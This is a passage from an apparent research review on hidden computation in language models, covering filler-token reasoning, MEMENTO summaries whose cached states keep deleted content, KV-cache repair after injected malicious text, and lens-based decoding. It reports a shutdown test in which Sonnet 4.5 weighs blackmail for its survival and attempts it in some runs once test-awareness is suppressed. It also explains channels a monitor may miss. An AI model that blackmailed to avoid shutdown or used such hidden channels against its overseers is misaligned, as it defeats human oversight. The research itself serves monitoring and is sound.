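Greenblatt used a similar scale, with solving times estimated by Opus 4.5, and found that repeating the problem multiplied a capable model's time on that scale by about 1.3. Filler raised the best models to about the same level. The two scales use different problems and estimates, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the increase from earlier models to GPT-6 Astra is almost sevenfold. For a monitor that reads only text, growth in what models can do without extra tokens is likely to matter more than filler.

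OpenAI's research points to the same trend. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Developers pursue both anyway. OpenAI treats the ability to reason without a chain of thought as an imperfect indicator of how hard a model is to monitor, but expects the chain of thought to become less informative as models grow more capable. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or would require long reasoning.

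## Decoding what a model computes over filler tokens

A researcher with access to a model's internal states can look directly at what it does at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues did this for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. One of their questions was "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" To answer without writing anything down, the model has to recall both numbers, 74 and 6, and add them internally to get 80. The researchers know these numbers, so they can search the internal states for them.

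Each prompt had the question on one line, a row of dots after the label "Filler:" on the next, and the word "Answer:" on the last. Five solved examples in the same format came before the question.

Filler helped only modestly on this task. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Of 1,500 questions, DeepSeek V3 answered 135 correctly with counting filler but incorrectly without it. Its net gain was small, so filler must also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones. The largest gain came on short chains of equations, where DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0%. Scrambled sequences helped less than ordered ones, and filler placed before the question did not help.

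Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler tokens when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy on the atomic numbers rose from 39% to 48%. On the equations, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 45.8% even when it produced the filler itself, in the form of 25 counting tokens.

### A relay through the dots

Attention weights show which routes information could take from the question to the answer. Brauer and colleagues measured them on a simpler task, with one fact to recall and one number given in the prompt. With or without filler, 70% to 90% of the attention from the position that produces the answer went to the instructions and the solved examples, leaving about a fifth for the question and anything after it.

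Without filler, the share of the answer position's attention going to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40 of about 60. With filler, that share fell to between 3% and 4% at the same layer, while a row of 10 dots received 13% and a row of 100 received 18%. In the middle layers, 5% to 12% of the dots' attention went to the question, and about 20% of the late dots' attention went to earlier dots. A relay through the dots had largely replaced the direct path from the question to the answer position.

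The weights don't prove that the dots pass on anything useful, since the dots could also be serving as extra attention sinks.

### Where each number appears

To find out what the filler positions hold, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and position. Among number tokens only, they checked how often the top-ranked one was the first atomic number, the second, or the sum. With 10 dots as filler, the first number appeared early in the filler and the second appeared later. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer.

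The table gives the layer and position where each number was easiest to read, based on the 244 of 1,000 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

| Number | Where it was clearest | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first number was therefore clearest at the label, not at a dot. Like the dots, the label is interesting because it is identical in every prompt and comes after the question. Finding the sum is less surprising, because the model is about to print it from that position. The separation of the two atomic numbers is more telling. Without filler, the lens showed them only weakly at the end of the question and the answer position, and they did not separate clearly.

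When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong answer, both atomic numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not. The missing sum is unsurprising, since a model that held the right sum in its last layers would probably have printed it. The readable atomic numbers are more informative, because they suggest that the model had recalled both facts and then failed to add them.

The pattern also appeared in Kimi K2, with counting filler and with longer rows of dots. These analyses used copies of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight. When the researchers repeated the DeepSeek V3 analysis on the official 8-bit version, the second number's peak moved by four positions and the other two peaks did not move. The Jacobian lens showed the same three peaks as the logit lens.

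### Transplanting part of the filler

Only an intervention can establish that the model uses these values. In the cache transplants on the one-fact task, the donor's answer rose from about rank 96 to about 11, but the model printed it only 13% of the time. The effect grew with filler length. Among pairs where the model had answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly, it printed the donor's answer 22% of the time.

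Complete swaps are probably rare because the answer position still has access to the target question, which leaves the model with two conflicting sources. In the equations task, the same kind of transplant changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time, but to the donor's answer only 6.4% of the time. The donor's answer still rose from about rank 236 to about rank 15, so the dots had supplied information specific to the donor question.

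Both experiments moved the whole row of dots at once. They show that the filler holds something that matters, but not which positions hold it or whether the logit lens had found the right ones. The atomic numbers allow a more precise test:

1. Take a row of 50 dots, which spans 53 token positions. Mark every position where, at one or more layers, the logit lens ranks the first atomic number top in more than 15% of correctly answered questions. This gives 12 positions.
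2. Pair questions that share the second element and differ in the first, such as iron plus carbon (32) and tungsten plus carbon (80).
3. Copy the cache from the iron question into the tungsten question at the 12 marked positions only, and measure how far "32" rises in the model's ranking.
4. Repeat with the other 41 positions, then with all 53.

Brauer and colleagues ran this test on 405 such pairs, then on 436 pairs that shared the first element and differed in the second. Before any transplant, the donor's answer ranked about 90th in both sets.

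| Number that differs | Positions copied | Rise in rank | Donor's answer printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it was readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it was readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions recovered 93% of the shift that the whole row produced, and the 16 positions recovered 85%. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it shows that the answer depends on the positions where the logit lens decoded information. If the model did not use that information, copying those positions should have had no more effect than copying others. General disturbance can't explain the result either, since copying 41 positions disturbs far more of the cache than copying 12. The paired questions share one element, so the shift must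 come from the element that differs, which means the information is specific to the question.

However, complete swaps were rare, and a rise of 65 places does not measure how much probability moved. The 15% threshold was the most lenient of the three the researchers tried, and the stricter ones marked fewer positions and weakened the result. They interpret this as a sign that the model stores each number across several positions instead of in one.

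Baherwani and colleagues found an even more diffuse signal in Qwen3-235B. They used the task of counting variables in code, where a list of animals works well as filler and the Fibonacci numbers work poorly. They recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy by copying the states of the whole animal filler into a run with Fibonacci filler at one of the first 30 or so layers. Copying a single position recovered nothing. The early-layer result is weak evidence about computation, because replacing every filler state near the start of the network is almost the same as replacing the filler text.

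Their probes are more informative. A probe on the average state over the animal filler identified the right count 70.0% of the time at layer 75, compared with 54.7% for Fibonacci filler, 56.0% with no filler, and 20% for guessing. Probes on individual positions found no meaningful signal.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. DeepSeek V3 also needed a dozen or more positions, and the patches in Qwen replaced one kind of filler with another, while the transplants replaced one question with another. But Qwen also improved at multiplication when the filler couldn't attend to the question, so a relay like DeepSeek V3's can't explain every gain.

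### A decoder that works without labels

Someone who already knows the answer can easily search for 74 and 6, but an auditor who suspected hidden computation would not know what to look for.

Earlier work had shown that the logit lens can help in a related case. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (Fang and Marks, 2025) trained a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. In the later middle layers, the lens often showed the English word the model was about to write in cipher. A second language model then turned these words into readable paragraphs. *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) had already applied the lens to a transformer trained to solve 3SUM with filler, and recovered the hidden steps from the lens's token rankings.

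Brauer and colleagues built a decoder for filler that needs no training and no knowledge of the right answer. It processes each question e in four stages:

1. Run the model and save the state at every layer l and filler position i.
2. For layers 30 to 60, use the logit lens to turn each state into a probability P_e(w | l, i) for every token w in the vocabulary. Subtract that token's average probability at the same layer and position over all the questions in the set, and keep the 30 tokens with the highest remainders:

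   r_e(w | l, i) = P_e(w | l, i) − mean P(w | l, i)

3. Add up each token's remainders over all these layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals:

   S_e(w) = Σ r_e(w | l, i)

4. Give the 50 tokens and their scores to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or concepts the first model was working with. The judge gives its best guess and up to 10 alternatives, without seeing the original question or answer.

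The subtraction removes tokens that appear regardless of the question. If the lens gives the word "Filler" a probability of 0.30 at a given position in every prompt, its remainder there is zero. If "74" has a probability of 0.40 in the tungsten question and 0.01 on average, its remainder is 0.39. The third stage then adds the remainders, so a token can score highly by being very strong at a few positions or faintly present at many.

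Subtraction doesn't always help. It raised the better judge's success on the atomic numbers from 73.8% to 82.4% with 10 dots as filler, but with counting filler it lowered the weaker judge's success, measured over its top 10 guesses, from 90.6% to 79.1%. Numbers are common at every counting position, so the subtraction can remove the tokens that the decoding is meant to recover.

One of the lists the researchers print begins with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". The number 5 is in sixth place and the fragment "Californ" is in eighth. Boron is element 5 and neptunium is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so the list appears to contain the whole calculation, partly in names.

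### How much the decoder recovers

The table shows how often the decoder found the hidden value in questions the model answered correctly. A value counted as found if it was among the top two tokens or the judge's top two guesses, and for the atomic numbers, both numbers had to be. In the letter task, the model has to give a letter from the name of a city or an element, and the hidden value is that name. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

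| Task | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

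Recovery therefore ranged from 35% to 85% without a judge and from 82% to 94% with Sonnet. (In an earlier version that did not include the equations, Brauer and colleagues reported 80% to 95%.)

The judge made by far the largest difference for DeepSeek V3's atomic numbers, where the second number often ranked just below the top two. In questions where at least one of the numbers missed the top two, the first was still in the list 92.5% of the time and the second 77.0% of the time. When the second number was in the list, it typically ranked third among the numbers.

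A capable judge might also guess well without reading anything from the model's states. When the researchers gave it the list from a different question, its accuracy fell to almost zero, so general knowledge of the task was not enough. They then ran two controls on the atomic numbers, with Sonnet as the judge:

- They removed everything except numbers from the list. Sonnet's success fell from 82.3% to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90.0% to 73.1% for Kimi K2, about what the decoder achieved with no judge.
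- They left the names in place but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones. Sonnet's success fell to 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

Sonnet did best when the list contained both the right numbers and the names that pointed to them. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects candidates from the list and does not invent them. That describes most of the gain, but in the second control the judge still got both numbers right in 28% to 39% of cases after they were removed from the list, presumably by working them out from names such as "boron". Those names also came from the model's states, so the judge was still using real evidence, but it was translating names into numbers as well as selecting. The judge added almost nothing in the equations, where the variables have nonsense names that it could not translate.

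The decoder can also help explain wrong answers. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers incorrectly, both numbers were in the decoder's top two results 55.4% of the time, compared with 34.0% when it added them correctly. The sum was in the top two only 2.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% for correct answers, which left more room for the two atomic numbers. The model failed differently on questions about capital cities. The city's name was readable less often when the answer was wrong (47.9% against 58.3%), so in some of these cases the model had probably failed to recall it.

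An auditor would have a harder job than these experiments suggest. The subtraction requires many prompts of the same kind with the same filler, whereas an auditor may have a single suspicious request. The judge was also given part of the answer. It was told that the tokens came from a calculation and was asked which two numbers the model had been thinking about.

### Dots compared with written steps

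The equations make it possible to compare filler with written reasoning on the same problem. One prompt sets bec to 50, defines cad as 2 × bec − 21, and asks for 2 × cad − 29, with a few irrelevant variables as distractions. The calculation runs

50 → 100 → 79 → 158 → 129

and the model has to compute every value after the first. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to track all five through 500 such problems in DeepSeek V3, under three conditions:

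- With no filler, the values appear at the answer position, with the early ones in earlier layers and the answer in later ones.
- With 25 dots, they appear in the same order from layer to layer, but spread across the dots.
- With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

The computation over filler tokens therefore looked more like the model's ordinary single pass, spread over more positions, than like written reasoning done silently. This fits the theoretical limit on filler tokens, which allow more parallel work but not more sequential steps.

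A model can still do a lot of computation within this limit. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that a model can sometimes start on the next step before it has the result of the previous one, by working on many combinations in parallel and discarding those that turn out not to apply.

The middle value, 79 in the example, was among the decoder's top five numbers 94.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the starting value, which the prompt states outright. The values in the dots were therefore not simply copied from the prompt. The researchers describe the comparison with written reasoning as visual and limited to a single task, and they do not claim that the two methods use different algorithms.

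### What the decoder could miss

Brauer and colleagues needed known answers to score against, so they chose tasks whose hidden values have names, such as numbers, elements and cities. These names can appear as a token or a short string of tokens. No single token stands for a plan or an intention to deceive someone. A good judge might infer one from related words in the list, but the researchers did not test this. Something like a set of probabilities over several options would be even harder to recover.

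The models were also under no pressure to hide anything. Training against such a decoder might change where or how a model stores its intermediate results. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) reports a somewhat encouraging case in which models trained towards a hidden objective left no trace of it in their output, but their internal states still contained the steps of the computation.

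A more basic limit is that the logit lens misses anything in the attention patterns or in directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. Switching to the Jacobian lens doesn't remove this limit.

Several studies suggest that those directions hold a great deal of information. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the part of the residual stream that directly determines the next token stays about the same size as models get wider, so the remainder grows. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) found that nine small GPT-2-type models did most of their processing in directions roughly perpendicular to the vocabulary and turned the result towards it only in the last few layers. If larger models work similarly, the decoder detects values fairly late, after the model has begun to put them into a form close to words.

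*Contrastive Projection* (2026) found that in three small models, a trained probe could detect a distinction between two uses of a noun, but the simplest vocabulary readout made it readable in only one. An empty list from the decoder is therefore weak evidence that a model computed nothing at the filler positions. A trained probe could cover more directions, but someone would first have to decide what to train it to find.

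The range of models is narrow too. The researchers studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 in depth. They decoded one model trained to reason in writing, Kimi K2.5, but only on the atomic numbers. Without a judge, the decoder found both numbers in 80.6% of the questions that Kimi K2.5 answered correctly. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) covers a different kind of model, which feeds its internal states back into itself instead of writing out steps. It cites preliminary findings that intermediate results of maths problems often appear among the top five vocabulary tokens in such models. Outside researchers can't run the decoder on Claude, Gemini or GPT, because it needs internal states that only the developers can read.

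## Written summaries whose internal states hold more than their words

When a model writes a summary, the internal states of the summary's tokens can contain details that the words leave out. A reader could mistake the summary for a complete account of the model's reasoning, which wouldn't happen with a row of dots because dots give no information about the question.

The clearest case is a memory-saving method that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and the cache keeps the keys and values of every token. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught models to reason in blocks and to write a short summary, or memento, of each block. Once the model finishes a summary, the software deletes the block's keys and values from the cache and keeps the summary's.

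### Reasoning in blocks

The training examples came from 228,000 existing reasoning traces. A language model scored each gap between sentences as a possible cut, an algorithm chose where to divide each trace into blocks, and a language model summarised each block. Blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. The models first learned the format with the whole text visible. In a second stage, the researchers hid each block as soon as its summary was complete, so that later tokens could attend only to the question, the summaries and the current block.

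One problem is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all integer arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. In its summary after the first block, Qwen3-32B writes that the common difference must divide both 20 and 30, and lists the candidates 1, 2, 5 and 10. These candidates are enough to finish the problem, since the corresponding tenth terms are 13, 22, 49 and 94, which add up to 178.

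On the 2026 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the method cut Qwen3-32B's peak cache size from 3.24 to 1.67 gigabytes, while accuracy fell from 75.2% to 72.6%.

Even the summaries used for training were incomplete. The instructions called for every logically relevant detail, and a second model sent weak summaries back for revision. Kontonis and colleagues had an independent model score the revised summaries on whether they could replace their blocks, and the average was 7.5 out of 10.

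### How omitted content survives

While the model writes a summary, every summary token can attend to the block being summarized. The summary's cached keys and values can therefore reflect anything in the block, even if the summary omits it, and deleting the block afterwards doesn't change them.

Suppose the first block in the example also tried a common difference of 4 and rejected it because the sequence reaches 24 but skips 34. The summary doesn't mention 4, but one of its tokens may have attended to the rejected attempt. That token's cached value could then contain a trace of the attempt, which a later block could use to avoid trying 4 again.

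Only the first layer's keys and values are exempt, because the model computes them before any attention has taken place.

The alternative is to restart after each summary, giving the model only the question and the summaries so far. In *Memento*, their blog post about the project, Kontonis and colleagues write that restarting would have been much easier to build. They rejected it because they suspected the summary's cached states held something useful that a restart would destroy.

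### Rebuilding the states from the words

To test this suspicion, they ran one trained model, Qwen3-8B, in two modes on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. In the normal mode, the model kept the states it had computed while writing each summary. In the restart mode, the model also wrote each summary with the block in view, but the software then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the question and the summaries alone, which changed the summaries' states but not their words.

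Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The restart figure is based on eight attempts at each problem and has a sampling error of about three points, so the 15-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the states carry significant information from the deleted blocks. Part of the drop may have another cause. Throughout training, the summaries' states had been computed with the block present, so the recomputed states differed from those the model was trained on, as well as holding less information. Unfamiliar states alone can hurt a model's performance, as can happen when researchers zero a state. Training a second model on recomputed states would separate the two effects, but the researchers didn't do this.

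An experiment on models without such training makes lost information the more likely explanation. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three ordinary models a list of facts followed by updates. In one example, the list first says that Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien. An update then changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers hid the outdated record and asked who employs the creator, according to either the updated or the original facts.

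In one condition, the text after the hidden record kept the states the model had computed before the record was hidden. In the other, the model recomputed those states with the record hidden and every token in its original position. The table shows the share of 600 questions of each kind that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Original facts, states kept | Original facts, states rebuilt | Updated facts, states kept | Updated facts, states rebuilt |
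|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 84.2% | 95.7% |

Rebuilding the states lowered accuracy on questions about the original facts by 20 to 41 points. Accuracy on the updated facts clearly improved in both Qwen models, so the drop wasn't simply due to the rebuilt states being unfamiliar, which should have hurt both kinds of question. Moving the old states to new positions without recomputing them changed accuracy on the original facts by at most 1.2 points. The later text's original states therefore held information about the hidden record, which helped with questions about the original facts and interfered with questions about the updated ones. These results don't show how much of the 15-point drop in MEMENTO has the same cause.

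### A passcode in a deleted block

The restart experiment shows that the model depends on the summaries' states, but it doesn't show what those states contain. To find out, Kontonis and colleagues took reasoning traces from the 2025 AIME and inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block, so that they could look for it in the states. The passcode had nothing to do with the problem, and the summaries didn't mention it.

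They then ran the model over each trace, hiding each block once its summary ended, and saved the keys and values at the summary tokens in the fourth layer and the last. They trained a small neural network as a probe to predict the five digits from these keys and values, because it can pick up more complicated patterns than a linear probe. They used 15,000 traces for each model and tested the probe only on passcodes absent from its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

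| Summary | Access to the passcode | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None, because it comes before the passcode | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Second | Direct, because the block was still visible | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third | None, because the block was gone | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The first summary is a control, and the probe did no better than guessing there. At the second summary, the probe got roughly two thirds of the digits right from the model's internal states, even though the summary's words give no information about the digits.

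The third summary could never attend to the passcode, but it could attend to the second summary and to the third block, which the model had read while able to attend to the second summary. The digits must therefore have reached the third summary in at least two steps. Each step needs its own attention layer, which is consistent with the difference between the two layers tested. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 51.6% of digits right at the second summary from the fourth layer alone, but only 10.8% at the third. From the last layer alone, it got 64.9% and 26.5%.

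These percentages are for single digits. If errors on the five digits were independent, the probe would recover a whole passcode from Qwen3-8B's second summary about 12% of the time and from its third about 0.14% of the time. A better probe might do more, so the results set a minimum on what the states hold. (Each accuracy also implies a minimum number of bits, the unit in which computer security measures covert channels.)

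Kontonis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a toy transformer with four layers and ten blocks. In its last layer, accuracy was 26.2% one block after the digits and 21.4% two blocks after, and it was still 1.3 times the guessing rate seven blocks after. Leakage stayed about the same while the toy model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. They conclude that the channel comes from the architecture and isn't learned. The architecture does make the channel possible, but a model with 77% accuracy has already learned a great deal, so the result shows only that further training on this task didn't increase the leakage.

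According to the blog post, leakage also grows with model size. That holds for the second summary but not for the third, where the larger Qwen model leaked slightly less.

The passcode was useless for solving the problem, and nobody asked the model for it, so this experiment shows only that specific content can be decoded from the summaries' states. The restart experiment shows that the model uses those states. Neither experiment identifies specific content that the summaries left out and the model later used.

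### Conclusions stored in later tokens

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) reports evidence of both at once outside MEMENTO. Li tested ordinary models on short prompts that combine a rule with a fact. For example, a customer may cancel an order only if its status is "pending". Li ran a prompt with one status, then replaced only the cached keys and values of the status itself with those for "shipped". The model still acted on the old status. Recomputing everything after the status produced the right decision.

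This could mean that later tokens hold either a copy of the old status or the decision itself. To find out which, Li kept the status the same and changed one token in the rule so that the opposite action became correct. Copying the cached states of the later tokens from one version to the other reversed the decision almost completely, while copying the states of the changed token had no effect. The later tokens must therefore have held the decision.

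In three models, the eight most influential positions accounted for 74% to 79% of the effect, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random ones. The information was concentrated at tokens such as punctuation marks and line breaks. In two other model families the difference was smaller, with 95% for the most influential positions and 48% for random ones.

The result changed when Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought before deciding. The model read the status again, and replacing the status's own internal states was enough to correct the decision. Visible reasoning can thus lead a model to reread the original text, though in MEMENTO that text is no longer available.

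### Reading only the summaries

Someone overseeing a model like this might rely on the summaries because they are about a sixth as long as the full reasoning. The summaries would show the conclusions that the model recorded, but later blocks can also draw on details that appear in no summary. A step might then seem to have no basis, or seem to follow from the summaries when it actually depends on something else.

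The blocks are ordinary text, and deleting them from the cache doesn't delete them from a log. An overseer who saves the whole output can still read every block.

If a developer saves only the summaries and later runs the model over them to compute activations for a monitoring probe, those activations will be missing the same kind of information as in the restart experiment. The probe can't detect information that came only from a deleted block. To detect it, the monitor would have to read the internal states as the model computes them, or recompute them from a full log with the same blocks hidden at the same points.

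Other methods for shortening reasoning let an overseer read either more or less of what the model carries forward than MEMENTO does. InftyThink and Accordion-Thinking restart from written summaries, so everything the model takes from its earlier reasoning has to pass through readable text. Other methods compress each stretch of reasoning into gist tokens, which have no readable content, and the model keeps only the cached states of those tokens. MEMENTO's summaries are much more informative to a reader than gist tokens, but they are also more likely to give the false impression that the text contains everything the model kept.

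Further training could change how much the model puts into words. Kontonis and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on the 2026 AIME from 57.3% to 64.9%. The reward depended almost entirely on correct answers, so it put little pressure on the model to write down anything that its states already supplied. The model began to write fewer and longer blocks, until the researchers capped their length. They didn't report measuring the hidden channel after this training, and they write that they don't know how far reinforcement learning could push it.

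The MEMENTO experiments found no safety-relevant content in the channel. The models worked on mathematics, science and programming, and the researchers decoded only content that they had planted. They did not test conversations or long-running agents, where a model would have more opportunity to form a plan that its overseer should know about.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, consider an agent that loads a file of instructions and later discovers that someone else put malicious text in it. By then, the cached state of every token after that text may reflect it. They found that deleting the malicious text's keys and values and reusing the rest of the cache can fail completely. Their remedy replaces those keys and values with learned ones to counteract the text's influence, but leaves the later states unchanged.

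The only exact fix is to recompute everything after the deleted text, which is slow in a long document. In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that recomputing a well-chosen 2% of the later tokens was enough for five models to answer between 89.6% and 100% of test questions as if the text had never been there. The other 98% kept the states that the model had computed while the deleted text was still in the context, so a correct answer after such a repair doesn't prove that the cache is free of the deleted text's influence.

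## Concepts a model holds silently while it reads or writes something else

A probe can find a planted passcode in a summary's states because its designers know what to look for, but someone overseeing ordinary text usually doesn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) describes a method that needs no labelled examples. For the state at any position, the method lists the words which that state makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later. In Claude models, the lists often contained concepts that appeared in neither the text the model was reading nor the text it was writing.

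### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens in earlier layers because it first converts each state into late-layer coordinates, using a matrix measured from the model.

Suppose a researcher nudges one number in the state at layer ℓ and position t, then tracks how every number in the final state changes, at that position and all later ones. If raising the first number by 0.01 raises the fifth number of the final state by 0.02, the rate of change is 2. The full table of such rates is called a Jacobian. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 passages of ordinary text and over pairs of positions:

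J_ℓ = mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ leaves every state unchanged, this is the logit lens. Averaging keeps a state's general tendency to make the model say a word and removes much of what is specific to one prompt.

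Counting effects on later positions also improves the lens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to comment, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A model probably retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where it is an unlikely next word but a plausible later one. Versions that count effects only at the current position do just slightly better than the logit lens.

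*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on a 34-layer Gemma model given the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26.

The model also uses many of these directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally says that the animal that spins webs has 8 legs. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of its states, it answered 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 70% of the time. The lens can therefore identify concepts that affect the model's answers, but confirming that a particular reading does so still requires a separate intervention.

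### Counting to five

Given the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply," Sonnet 4.5 prints only the count. But while the model writes the numbers, the lens ranks "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" near the top in its middle layers. The lens also shows "halfway" and "done" there, which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it shows the next word of the output instead.

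Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth from 0 to 100 and find this kind of content between about layers 38 and 92. The counting example comes from reading the model's states without intervening on them, and the model was prompted to introspect, so the example shows only that the model's states can follow a second instruction while its output follows the first.

In a more systematic test, models copied a sentence about a crooked painting after being told to think about something else. When they were told to think about citrus fruits, "orange" topped the list at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly". When they were told to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared there, followed by "seven" in later layers. Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared. But mentioning the target in the prompt worked nearly as well as an instruction to focus on it, so much of the effect may come from the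 mention.

When the model had to think about fruit and do the arithmetic at once, the two tasks usually showed up at different tokens. In one example, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer to the sum at "on". Across many trials, when either the fruit or the answer was among the top ten words at a token, the other was also there only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. A monitor that read only one of those tokens would usually have missed one of the tasks.

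### Reactions to a user's message

A chat model begins to form its response before its turn starts. In one test, a user mentions having taken Tylenol and, without expressing any concern, says "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", in layer 58, the lens shows "safe" if the dose was 1,000 milligrams and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it was 8,000.

The researchers compared this with the base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. At the same word, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the warnings appeared in the base model only once it began writing its reply. The same difference showed up in nine messages that mentioned a bereavement in passing and ten that described a hazard. In the trained model, words such as "grief" or "danger" typically reached the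 top of the list somewhere in the user's message, at layers 38 to 92.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't remove these reactions to see whether the replies changed. Two other experiments suggest that what a model represents at the tokens of a user's message can affect its reply. In the first, they told the model that they might have planted a thought in it, and added the "lightning" direction at every token of the user's question. The model later reported a thought about lightning. Across many concepts, it named the planted one in 54% of trials. The rate fell to 9% when they switched off the 1% of attention heads best suited to copying such content between positions. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

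The second experiment used content the model had produced itself. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B, the last of which had made the model happy or sad, depending on the version, and the model had to give its next choice as a single letter. At the full stop ending the message, between layers 38 and 79, the lens showed words for repeating the choice in the happy version and for switching in the sad one. Swapping the directions for these words between the versions reversed both choices. Nanda found this especially convincing because predicting the next token gives a model no obvious reason to represent a strategy at that full stop.

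### Signs that the model recognises a test

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens shows "leverage" as the model reads about the affair and "survival" as it reads about the shutdown. The lens also shows "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

Here the researchers intervened by removing 28 directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark" at every position in layers 38 to 92. They ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

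Nanda considers the result confounded because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and a model that never writes down its suspicion may behave differently for that reason alone. But Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. A 7% rate would have produced about four attempts in those runs. A cleaner experiment would stop the model from writing these words without changing its internal states. Because the removal covered every position, the experiment also can't show whether recognition while reading the emails mattered separately from recognition during the model's own reasoning.

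Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens's readings of "fictional" and "simulation" to build a simple score for test recognition. They averaged it over the same range of layers at the start of each Claude Opus 4.6 turn in a set of audit transcripts. A second method, which translates internal states into sentences, had flagged 198 of about 94,000 such positions. The score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. This figure measures agreement between two imperfect tools, and Nanda notes that both rely on the structure of the model's vocabulary. The score was also higher in ten of 16 sets of tests than in ordinary Claude conversations. It would need more context to serve as an alarm, since a conversation about novels could also raise "fictional".

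### Tool results and routine output

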